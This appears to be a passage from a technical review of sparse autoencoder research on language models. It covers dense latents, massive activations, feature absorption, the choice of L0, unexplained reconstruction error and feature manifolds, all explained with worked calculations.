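Position latents track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. It makes sense for a network to keep this information at all times, because the chance of a full stop depends on how long the sentence already is. When Sun and colleagues added line breaks purely for layout, the paragraph latents did not respond to them, so these latents seem to track real paragraphs. Paragraph latents are harder to separate from sentence latents, since paragraphs also end with full stops, and some may be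 mixtures of the two variables. The test also measures only correlation, so it doesn't show that the network uses these directions to predict text.

Context-binding latents are a class of dense latents that stay active over long stretches of text, but their apparent meaning changes from one text to the next. A pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that the directions of these latents work like registers that hold the current topic.

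They tested this by steering Gemma. As it continued a text, they removed the pair's own contribution and added one of the two directions at twice its earlier strength in that text. Another language model then judged which partner's passages the continuation resembled more. For several pairs, most of the changes went the intended way (81.5% for one pair in layer 13). For the eleven best pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the comparison passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

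So these directions affect what the model writes, and the effect depends on the context. It is less certain that they are registers. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that a direction has one general meaning that is too abstract for a person or a judge model to name, which could produce the same results.

The evidence is firmer for some of the nullspace latents, because researchers can test a known mechanism. A model's last step multiplies the activation vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every next token. Some directions hardly change these scores but make up a large part of the vector's length. Gemma rescales the vector to a standard size just before this step, so a larger component in one of these directions makes everything else smaller.

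Suppose the part of the vector that affects the token scores has length 3, and the part that doesn't has length 4 and is at right angles to it. The whole vector has length 5, so if the model rescales it to length 1, the first part shrinks to 0.6. Without the second part, the first would have length 1 after rescaling, and the differences between token scores would be 1.67 times as large. The prediction would be more confident and so have lower entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over different tokens.

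Sun and colleagues found that removing the directions of some of these latents changed the entropy much more than removing those of 50 randomly chosen latents. Removing one pair had an especially large effect, lowering the entropy. Most of the effect disappeared when they froze the rescaling factor at its original value, as the mechanism predicts. Nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents in the last layer, but some had almost no effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues speculate that those may track something else.

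Alphabet latents, by contrast, concern the next token rather than the current one, and raise or lower the scores of many tokens with the same initial letter. One latent, active on 16% of tokens, mainly affects the scores of tokens that start with R, such as "_RI" and "getR". The SAE for the last layer has 114 alphabet latents, but only 21 are dense. Others are much narrower, such as one for "br" that is active on 0.6% of tokens. This looks like feature splitting, with a dense latent for the letter alongside sparse ones for common prefixes. Sun and colleagues classified these latents by their decoder weights, which show the direct effect on token scores, but didn't test how much the network's predictions depend on that effect.

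Meaningful-word latents respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than to words like "the" and "in". This broad group predicted their activity better than single parts of speech did. Its score was about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That leaves much of their activity unexplained, so "meaningful-word" is probably an approximate label.

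The last class is a pair of latents that reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, reported that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance. Sun and colleagues narrowed that claim considerably by finding that, apart from this pair, dense latents had little of their length in even the top five components. The pair remained when they changed the dictionary size or L0, but its meaning is unclear.

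The six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents in Gemma. Sun and colleagues don't claim that the rest are meaningful, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

In some models, the first principal component causes a much bigger problem than in Gemma. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, where this component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. Early layers produce these values, which create attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention from other tokens largely regardless of their meaning.

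Massive activations are often rare, so a direction can dominate the variance without being dense. In Llama 3.1 8B, they mostly occur on the first token of a text, and leaving out that token reduces the component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. By Dorrell's rule, a single latent should be enough for a signal that is near its minimum most of the time, but that rule depends on the L1 penalty, which TopK doesn't have.

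Without it, an SAE can rebuild one direction from many different sets of latents. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it. Two latents with the directions

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta \, v \pm \sin\theta \, u$$

can reproduce $a v$ exactly if each has the value $a / (2\cos\theta)$, because the parts along $u$ cancel. For $a = 4$ and $\theta = 60°$, both latents have the value 4. Any other angle below 90° works too, and so does any other choice of $u$. The squared error is zero each time, so as long as there is room for both latents among the $k$, TopK training has no reason to prefer one solution to another or to a single latent along $v$.

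Delisle and Tan found that SAEs do learn such combinations, and that the combinations change from one training run to the next. For each latent, they measured how much the model's cross-entropy rose when they set the latent to zero. They then searched for the 50 latents with the largest effects in SAEs with different random starting weights, counting two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Qwen 2.5 7B and three Pythia models gave similar results.

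The latents that rebuild the dominant direction are only about 1% of the live dictionary, but many of them rank near the top in importance. Removing one does so much damage mostly because the remaining latents no longer cancel out outside the dominant direction. In the example with two latents, the pair leaves no error, but removing one leaves a squared error of 16, of which 12 lies along $u$, where the original activation had no component. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each latent's contribution that lies outside the dominant direction. In four models, this caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent.

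The result depends partly on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's positive values with other positive values from the same latent instead of with zero, 83% of the top 50 in GPT-2 had a match, but only 27.5% did in Pythia 1.4B. The problem is also absent in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where the dominant direction holds the smallest share of variance and 87% and 92% of the most important latents recurred. So this confusion affects the Gemma findings of Sun and colleagues less, but those findings may not carry over to models with stronger massive activations.

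An L1 penalty fixes most of the instability. The penalty grows with the total value of the latents, which is 8 for the two latents in the example above but would be only 4 for a single latent along $v$. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of important latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error. Most of the top 50 latents were still partly aligned with the dominant direction, but different runs now learned similar ones. The same kind of penalty favours merging separate features in Bushnaq's example, but it helps here because it gives one solution a lower loss than the others.

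### An inflated score

The dominant direction also distorts the usual measure of reconstruction quality, the share of activation variance that an SAE explains. Let $w_1$ be the first principal component's share of the variance. The SAEs reconstruct this component almost perfectly, so nearly all of the error is in the remaining share, $1 - w_1$. This gives

$$\text{unexplained share of all variance} \approx (1 - w_1) \times \text{unexplained share of the rest}$$

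In Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The usual score, total variance explained, therefore understated the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890. In the other models, the SAEs missed at least 12% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Whether a published SAE has this problem depends largely on preprocessing. In the original Gemma Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the fraction of variance left unexplained was only 2% to 5% larger outside the dominant direction than overall. In Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs from Qwen's developers, it was typically almost 100 times larger. However, the developers had excluded tokens with extreme activations from training. When Delisle and Tan also excluded such tokens, about 0.8% of the activations, the difference nearly disappeared.

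To fix this, they subtract each activation vector's component along the dominant direction, train the SAE on what is left, and add the exact component back to the reconstruction. The language model still receives the signal it needs for its attention sinks, but the SAE no longer has to represent that signal with sparse latents.

In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the 50 most important latents then recurred, compared with between 4% and 39.5% before. Inserting the reconstructions harmed the models' predictions up to 44% less. In Qwen, the error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9%, probably because the SAE had more latents available for other content. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in standard SAEs had directions at least slightly aligned with the dominant one.

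The gains were much smaller in the other models, where the error outside the dominant direction fell by only 0.8% to 4.9%. Even in Qwen, the SAE missed more than a fifth of the variance outside that direction. Across the whole dictionary, the share of latents that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%. Important latents became easier to explain in GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models, but harder in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. When Delisle and Tan used latents to classify texts by topic or sentiment, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

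A simpler option for an existing SAE is to leave the latents aligned with the dominant direction out of the importance ranking. This raised the share of latents that recurred to between 77.5% and 96%, without retraining. It makes the ranking more trustworthy but doesn't change the SAE's reconstruction errors.

### In which sense do SAEs miss dense signals?

These results count against the broad claim that SAEs leave dense signals out of their reconstructions. Gemma's SAEs have dense latents for position, output entropy and the first letter of the next token. But Sun and colleagues started from latents that the SAEs had learned, so their method could not have found a dense feature that had no latent. Such features could account for some of the variance that Delisle and Tan's SAEs failed to reconstruct, although rare features could account for it just as well.

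Both theory and measurements show that SAEs split dense variables into opposite latents, which is the mildest way to miss a feature.

SAEs also spread one signal over many latents, at least for massive activations. But the latents that rebuild the dominant direction are quite different from the "giraffe" latent in Bushnaq's example. A giraffe latent would probably recur in every run because it stands for a real pattern in the data, whereas the combinations that Delisle and Tan found are arbitrary. None of these experiments tested whether SAEs fold a dense variable such as size into sparse latents for particular animals. If they do, looking at dense latents might not reveal this, because there may be no dense latent to find.

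There is also good evidence that researchers have dismissed some latents too quickly. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a 2025 post about the extra density penalty, warned that splitting dense latents might improve interpretability scores while making the SAE less faithful to what the network represents. Those who replied accepted that this was plausible.

The findings in Gemma make that worry more serious. A penalty that removes every dense latent would also remove or split the ones that track position and entropy. But if some of the unexplained dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, as Sun and colleagues suspect, splitting those would be an improvement. They say that how to tell the two kinds apart is an open problem.

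## What happens to broad features that are only moderately sparse?

Many concepts, such as "animal" and "starts with the letter S", come up less often than a feature like a token's position in a sentence but much more often than what a typical latent responds to. SAEs usually learn latents for these concepts, but the latents are often inactive on tokens where the concept clearly applies.

### How a narrow latent absorbs a broad feature

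Suppose a network represents "animal" and "elephant" with two directions at right angles. Both features have size 1, and "animal" is active whenever "elephant" is. As with the colour-and-shape pairs, representing an elephant with two separate latents adds 2 to the L1 penalty, while one combined latent adds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The loss is therefore lowest when the "elephant" latent covers both features and the "animal" latent is active for every animal except elephants. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

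They also proved that an SAE can move towards this solution gradually without making its reconstructions any worse. Let $a$ and $e$ be the directions for "animal" and "elephant", and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The "animal" latent has encoder weights $a - \delta e$ and decoder direction $a$. The "elephant" latent has encoder weights $e$ and decoder direction $e + \delta a$. For any other animal, the activation vector is $a$, and only the "animal" latent is active. For an elephant, the vector is $a + e$, the "animal" latent has the value $1 - \delta$, and the "elephant" latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is then

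$$(1 - \delta)\,a + (e + \delta a) = a + e$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. The two latents add up to $2 - \delta$, so the penalty keeps falling until absorption is complete.

In this proof the "elephant" direction gets longer as $\delta$ rises, which a standard SAE doesn't allow. If its length is fixed at one, the latent's value has to grow to $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ instead, and the total on elephants becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. This total still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion holds with a smaller saving. An L0 penalty falls only at the last step, when the "animal" latent switches off and one latent is active instead of two.

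This calculation doesn't use the density of "animal", only the fact that one feature implies the other. But a broad feature is more vulnerable than a narrow one because it has many narrower features beneath it, and each one with its own latent can create another gap where the broad feature's latent is inactive. If the dictionary had a latent for every kind of animal, the "animal" latent might never be active.

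A small dictionary doesn't offer much protection against absorption either. Absorption needs no extra latents, because the "elephant" latent already exists and only has to change direction. A limited dictionary does discourage the combinations in Bushnaq's animal-drawing example, since those require additional latents.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the argument on synthetic data with four known features in 50 dimensions. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them, including the dense one. When one of the rare features could be active only with the dense one, the SAE learned exactly the pattern in the proof.

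Absorption can also be partial. If "animal" varies in strength, a merged latent can't always get the proportions right, so the SAE uses the "animal" latent to make up the difference. In one such experiment, the broad feature's latent had a value of 1.00 when that feature was active alone but only 0.22 when the narrow feature was active too. With both active, it fell to zero if the broad feature was somewhat weaker than usual. Absorption can also happen when the narrow feature sometimes occurs without the broad one. When this was the case 5% of the time, the broad feature's latent still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

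### First letters in real models

To find where a latent fails to fire when it should, researchers need a broad feature whose correct value they know for every token. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They call spelling features dense, but a first-letter feature is active on fewer than 4% of tokens on average, since there are 26 letters.

Researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples in the prompt, then asked it for the first letter of many words. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors at these words and found the Gemma Scope latents that best matched each probe. No SAE was as accurate as the probes. Latents from SAEs with a low L0 tended to miss many words but raise few false alarms, and latents from SAEs with a high L0 tended to do the opposite.

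In one example of the problem, an SAE for layer 3 has a latent that is active on most tokens that start with S but inactive on "short". A different latent activates on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". The second latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But its activation is about five times as strong, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent does.

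Removing the "short" latent harmed Gemma's spelling of "short" more than removing any other latent. But when Chanin and colleagues first took the probe's direction out of that latent, removing the rest of it no longer had a significant effect. The network was therefore using the information about the letter S, which the SAE had stored in a latent that seems to be only about the word "short".

To count such cases, they looked for words where the probe identifies the letter correctly but no latent for that letter is active. They recorded absorption if one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. By this measure, absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including L1 SAEs for small Llama and Qwen models and TopK SAEs for the Llama model. It was more common in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. The measure probably undercounts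 absorption, since it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the letter's direction. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has already copied the letter to a later token.

Someone who reads the S latent's strongest examples would conclude that it detects words starting with S, because those examples don't include the S words it misses. A latent for deception might have similar gaps.

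### Why nested latents are unstable

More recent theory suggests that SAEs can hardly avoid absorption as long as they minimise the usual loss. Dorrell derived a condition that any two latents must meet at an optimum of the L1 loss. Let $z$ be the value of the "elephant" latent and $m$ its average over all tokens, and take only the tokens on which the "animal" latent is inactive. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two latents' directions, then $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and the largest value of

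$$\frac{z - m}{m}$$

on those tokens. If the "elephant" latent is never active without the "animal" latent, $z$ is always zero there, and the expression is always −1. The cosine then has to be 1, which would make the two latents duplicates. So an optimal dictionary can't contain a broad latent together with a distinct narrower latent that is active only alongside it.

Absorption can remove the conflict by leaving a gap in the broad latent, so that the two are no longer active together. Feature splitting can also remove it, by replacing the broad latent with several narrower ones. Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents, but he did find some when he ran the same SAE on text unlike its training data. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words was active every time a latent for "as" and "like" was.

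Finding no nested latents in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the network lacks nested features. The gaps also depend on the words and topics in the SAE's training data, and a latent could behave quite differently on other text.

Matryoshka SAEs are one attempt to prevent absorption. They require the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct each activation vector without the rest, so the error rises when a broad latent fails to fire on an input that contains its feature.

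### What happens when L0 is too low

*Sparse but Wrong* shows experimentally how a low L0 leads SAEs to mix correlated features. Its first experiment used five known features in 20 dimensions. Each was active on 40% of inputs, so an input had two active features on average. One feature, $f_0$, tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. The SAEs used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents but lets the number vary between inputs.

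The SAE recovered all five features with an L0 of 2, but with an L0 of 1.8 it didn't, even though training started from the correct solution. The latents for the other four features each mixed in some of $f_0$'s direction, but none of each other's. When $f_0$ instead tended to be absent while the others were active, those latents mixed in a negative component of $f_0$'s direction.

The reason is clearest when there is never room for $f_0$'s own latent. Suppose $f_0$ has size 1 and is active on 40% of all inputs, but on 60% of inputs that contain $f_1$. The best constant guess for $f_0$ is 0.4, which the decoder's offset can add to every input. On inputs with $f_1$, the best guess is 0.6, so the $f_1$ latent can reduce the error by adding the other 0.2. This lowers the average squared error on these inputs from 0.28 to 0.24. The $f_1$ latent now predicts $f_0$ slightly better, but it describes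 $f_1$ less accurately because its output includes some of $f_0$.

A larger experiment used 50 correlated features. The most common was active on 34.5% of inputs and the least common on 5%, with an average of 11 active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst affected.

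About 40 of these 50 features are dense by the usual 10% threshold, so this is direct evidence that an SAE can learn dense features if it has enough active latents. But this is an easy case because the features were orthogonal in 100 dimensions, so the SAE had no superposition to undo.

A low L0 also distorts comparisons between SAEs. At an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built by hand from the true features had an error of 4.88. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the hand-built one, although their latents barely resembled any true feature. Papers usually plot reconstruction quality against L0 and prefer the SAE with the lower error at each L0, so at a low L0 they would rank an SAE with the correct features below one with mixed latents.

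### Finding a suitable L0

Nobody knows the true number of active features in a real model, but *Sparse but Wrong* proposes an indirect way to estimate it. If each latent's direction matches a single feature, most directions should barely overlap with any given activation vector, because most features are absent from it. A latent whose direction mixes many features will overlap with many more vectors.

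The method subtracts the decoder's offset from each activation vector in a batch, then computes the dot product of the result with each latent's direction. It sorts all the dot products and takes the value at the rank that corresponds to the $n$th-highest latent per vector. Here $n$ must be well above any plausible L0, so that in a good SAE the value belongs to latents that should be inactive. A high value is a sign of mixing. In the experiment with 50 features, the value was lowest when L0 was 11, the correct number.

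For BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the value was lowest at an L0 of about 200 to 250. On one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small groups of latents also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks at roughly these L0s. Most of the public SAEs in the paper's survey have an L0 below 100.

The estimate is still rough. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the value stayed almost flat over a wide range above 200, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. The method also requires training a series of SAEs, and an automatic version that adjusts L0 during training needed a lot of tuning on real models.

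The L0s that worked best in the first-letter experiments were much lower. Chanin and colleagues found that the latents for letters were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. They warned against treating these numbers as optimal because the results varied a lot between letters. But the difference suggests that the best L0 depends on which features you care about.

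An L0 that is too high also causes mixing. In the experiment with 50 features, an SAE with an L0 of 18 learned some mixtures, though many of its latents were still correct. When L0 exceeds the number of active features, the SAE can use the extra latents in many ways that reproduce the input equally well. On Gemma, the overlaps were as widely spread at an L0 of 2,000 as at an L0 of 10. At 750, some latents seemed purer than at 200 and others more mixed, so a single setting may be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs performed better at a high L0, possibly because each latent has its own threshold.

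Starting L0 too high seems safer than starting it too low. The SAE learned the true features when L0 began at 20 and fell to the correct 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 began at 2 and rose to 11.

A better L0 would probably weaken absorption but not reverse it. As with colours and shapes, a TopK SAE with room for both latents can reproduce elephants perfectly with or without absorption, so nothing in training favours keeping the two features separate.

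### What the reconstruction leaves out

Although an absorbed feature still reaches the reconstruction through the wrong latent, SAEs lose some other information entirely. Gao and colleagues found that the error of their SAEs approached a floor above zero as they added latents. They speculated that activations contain some denser structure that SAEs can't capture.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the error vector $x - \hat{x}$ for about 247,000 tokens, fitted a linear map to predict it from the activation vector, and tested the map on held-out tokens.

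The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and a linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70% to 95%. Shrinkage alone would not produce this result. If the error were always a fixed share of $x$, it would be trivial to predict, but the predicted error would point in the same direction as $x$, and the cosine between the two was only about 0.5.

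Linear predictability matters because it can indicate that the SAE is missing a feature. Suppose an SAE has no latent for a feature whose direction is orthogonal to everything else. The feature's whole contribution then ends up in the error, and a linear map can recover it by projecting $x$ onto that direction. Errors that the SAE introduces, for example by activating the wrong latent, depend on thresholds and are harder to predict linearly. Engels and colleagues therefore think that the linear part of the error consists largely of what the SAE has not learned, and the nonlinear part mostly of errors it introduces.

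They tested this interpretation by treating an SAE's reconstructions as the original activations, so that they knew every feature. They removed some latents and added noise to either the activations or the reconstructions. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. The method failed when they built the activations from random directions, so it depends on how a model's features are arranged.

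Larger dictionaries reduce only some of the error. For SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the share of variance left unexplained by $W$ latents as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

When they added the linear prediction of the error to the reconstruction, the unexplained share was about 0.122 whatever the size of the dictionary. Together, the two results divide the error into three parts:

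| Part of the error | 16,384 latents | 1 million latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, shrinks as the dictionary grows | 12.5% | 3.4% |
| Linear, remains at any size | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Nonlinear | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Total variance unexplained | 31.1% | 22.0% |

The split between the two linear parts relies on extrapolating the curve well beyond the largest SAE, which had about a million latents. If the curve had no constant floor, the 6.4% would also be features that a larger dictionary could learn.

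All these SAEs also have the same L0, so a larger dictionary offers a better choice of latents but still only about 60 active ones per token. The nonlinear share fell when L0 was higher. If the right L0 for this model is closer to the 200 or more that *Sparse but Wrong* found for a smaller Gemma, part of the apparent floor comes from the limit on active latents.

### Does the remaining error matter to the network?

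Engels and colleagues inserted SAE reconstructions into Gemma 2 9B and added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps helped slightly more than that. An SAE that misses a third of the variance therefore loses information the network uses, and the errors it introduces do about as much damage for their size.

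The linear and nonlinear parts of the error seem to differ slightly in what they contain. New SAEs trained on each part left 54% of the linear error and 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained, and the latents from the linear part scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. This fits the idea that the linear part contains more unlearned features. But because the new SAE still missed over half of the linear error, the result is weak evidence that the linear error is made of sparse features.

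Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower, more accurate method of choosing the active latents. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear share barely changed. This suggests the problem lies in the dictionary or the limit on active latents, or that some of the network's variables don't have fixed directions.

### Is the missing part dense?

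Engels and colleagues use "dense" differently, to describe any component of activations that doesn't fit into a few linear directions, such as random noise or nonlinear features. Such a component could be present on every token without containing any dense features in the usual sense.

We also can't use linear predictability to determine how sparse a missing feature is, because a linear map that reads off the feature's direction works the same way whether the feature is active on 1% of tokens or 60%.

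There is more direct evidence that rare features are missing. The part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary grows is easiest to explain as features that were too rare to get a latent in a smaller SAE. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

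O'Neill and colleagues also trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. These SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at a similar L0, and less of their error was linearly predictable. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that SAEs trained on general text use their latents on common patterns and have too few left for specialised ones.

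That is plausible, but a narrow dataset also makes the task easier in other ways. It contains fewer different features, and some that are rare in general text become dense. A feature for medical content might be active on nearly every token, so the decoder's offset could represent most of it without a latent. The improvement therefore doesn't come only from learning rare features, although they probably account for much of it.

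Theory offers some guidance on what an SAE can afford to leave out. Dorrell derived a condition for the residual, his term for the error vector, at an optimum of the L1 loss. It compares the direction of a missing feature with that of each latent. Suppose the missing feature has size $s$ and density $p$, and occurs independently of the latent. With the $\lambda$ of the standard loss, the cosine $c$ between the two directions must satisfy

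$$-\frac{\lambda}{2ps} \le c \le \frac{\lambda}{2(1 - p)s}$$

If the condition fails, the SAE could lower its loss by using the latent to represent some of the missing feature. If the directions are at right angles, $c$ is zero and the condition holds at any density. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, a missing feature with a density of 1% can have a cosine of at most 0.05 with the latent, and one with a density of 50% can have a cosine of up to 0.1. A stronger penalty raises both limits.

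The condition is much stricter for features that depend on one another. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "Labrador", then "Labrador" is never active while the "dog" latent is inactive, so the range of allowed cosines shrinks to a single positive number. The "dog" latent therefore has to tilt towards "Labrador", even if the network represents the two at right angles. Missing features that are predictable from other latents thus tend to be absorbed into them, while independent features can stay in the residual.

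An SAE will leave out an independent feature only if it has no latent to spare or the feature is weak. Dorrell shows that another latent can lower the loss whenever the error vector is longer than $\lambda/2$ on any token, which matches the size a feature needs to get its own latent. When latents are scarce, leaving out a common feature raises the loss more than leaving out a rare one of the same size. So under an L1 penalty, we should expect the missing features to be mostly weak or rare. We would not expect a strong, dense, independent feature to be missing unless training got stuck in a poor solution. These results describe an idealised SAE that always chooses the best latent values, and the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

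The persistent 6.4% could still include dense features. Engels and colleagues suggest that some subspaces may be hard for SAEs to learn, and propose giving SAEs a small extra channel that can be active on every token. If a channel with only a few dimensions removed most of the persistent linear error, that would be good evidence for a few dense features. If it took hundreds of dimensions, many rare features would be the more likely explanation.

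## Are features separate units or points on a continuum?

Anyone who says that an SAE misses features is assuming that the network has a definite list of them. That assumption could be wrong in three ways. A feature's value may vary along a curve or surface, as the time of day does. Features may divide into more and more specific ones with no natural stopping point, so that "dog", "Labrador" and "old black Labrador" are equally good units. And features may range continuously from almost never active to always active, with no natural line between sparse and dense.

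The claim that features vary continuously needs different evidence from the claim that they exist at every level of detail. Temperature varies continuously but could still be a single, well-defined feature. Conversely, a network could have only on-or-off features and still have them at every level of detail.

There is little evidence about density. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, sorted the latents of some Gemma Scope SAEs by density. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, density fell roughly as a power of rank, by a factor of about 30 in an SAE with 16,000 latents and about 14 in one with 32,000. This suggests that the 10% threshold for dense latents is only a convention. However, the fit leaves out the 100 densest latents, and about that many were dense in the SAE for Gemma's last layer. Absorption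 and learned combinations also change how often latents are active, so the densities of the network's features could be quite different from those of the latents.

### Continuous values

The complaint about continuous quantities comes from the comment in which Bushnaq described the animal-drawing network. His second example was a network that processes images using two continuous variables, "tree" and "size". Images contain many brown, branchy structures, and the network summarises each one by how tree-like it is and how large it is.

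Every object is then a point in a plane. Bushnaq thought an SAE trained on these points might have latents for "bush" (medium on "tree", low on "size"), "house" (low on "tree", high on "size") and "fir" (high on both). A larger dictionary might separate checkerberry bushes from honeyberry bushes, because they differ in size. All these latents would be easy to interpret, but the network would have no variable for bushes or firs.

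The penalty favours such latents for the same reason it favours a giraffe latent. If a fir has the value 4 on both variables, its latent also covers anything with the same ratio of "tree" to "size", such as an object with the value 2 on both. The SAE therefore divides the plane into wedges, and a larger dictionary can make the wedges narrower.

### Tiling a circle

Researchers call a curve or surface of possible values a manifold, and say that latents tile it when each one covers a small part. For example, a network might represent the time of day on a circle of radius 1. Suppose an SAE has $n$ latents whose directions are evenly spaced in the plane of the circle, and only one can be active at a time. The reconstruction is worst for a point halfway between two neighboring directions, at an angle of $\pi/n$ from each. The best value for either latent is then $\cos(\pi/n)$, which leaves a squared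 error of $\sin^2(\pi/n)$.

If two latents can be active at once, four directions (up, down, left and right) are enough to reproduce every point exactly. Adding more latents still lowers the L1 penalty, because the two active ones point closer to the target. With $n$ latents, the two active values in an exact reconstruction add up to $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$ on average.

| Directions | Worst squared error with one active latent | Average L1 total with two active latents |
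| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.02 | 1.01 |

The L1 total can't fall below 1, so most of the gain comes from the first few extra latents. When Michaud and colleagues used an L1 penalty to train SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as the SAEs tiled the circle more finely, and levelled off only after dozens of latents.

Even a small gain can matter if the manifold is often active. Suppose the circle is active on 10% of tokens and $\lambda = 0.1$. Going from 8 to 24 latents lowers the average loss by a little under 0.0005, or about 0.00003 for each extra latent. A latent for an ordinary feature of size 1 and density $p$ would lower it by about $0.9p$. On average, each extra latent on the circle therefore lowers the loss more than a latent for such a feature would if the feature were active on fewer than about one token in 30,000. Many of the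 latents that Bricken and colleagues found were rarer than that.

### Does tiling use up the dictionary?

Michaud and colleagues worked out when this becomes a serious problem. They assumed that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie at right angles, so training only has to decide how to divide $N$ latents among the features. If feature $i$ has density $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

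$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$$

If every feature is either on or off, each needs only one latent, and the best SAE with $N$ latents learns the $N$ most common features. For manifolds, suppose the loss on manifold $i$ with $n$ latents is $L_i(n) = n^{-\beta}$, and its frequency $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When $\beta$ is small, adding latents keeps reducing a manifold's loss, but slowly. A large $\alpha$ means that frequency falls quickly with rank $i$.

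The number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to $N$ when $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, but only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ when $\beta$ is smaller. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about four times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to cause this slower growth. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

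Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real SAEs are in this situation, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real network. They estimated $\beta$ by training SAEs on artificial manifolds. It was about 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions, and on some spheres the SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off.

But all the points on these spheres were the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would for a feature that can be weak or strong, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this the best reason to doubt that manifolds cause problems in practice.

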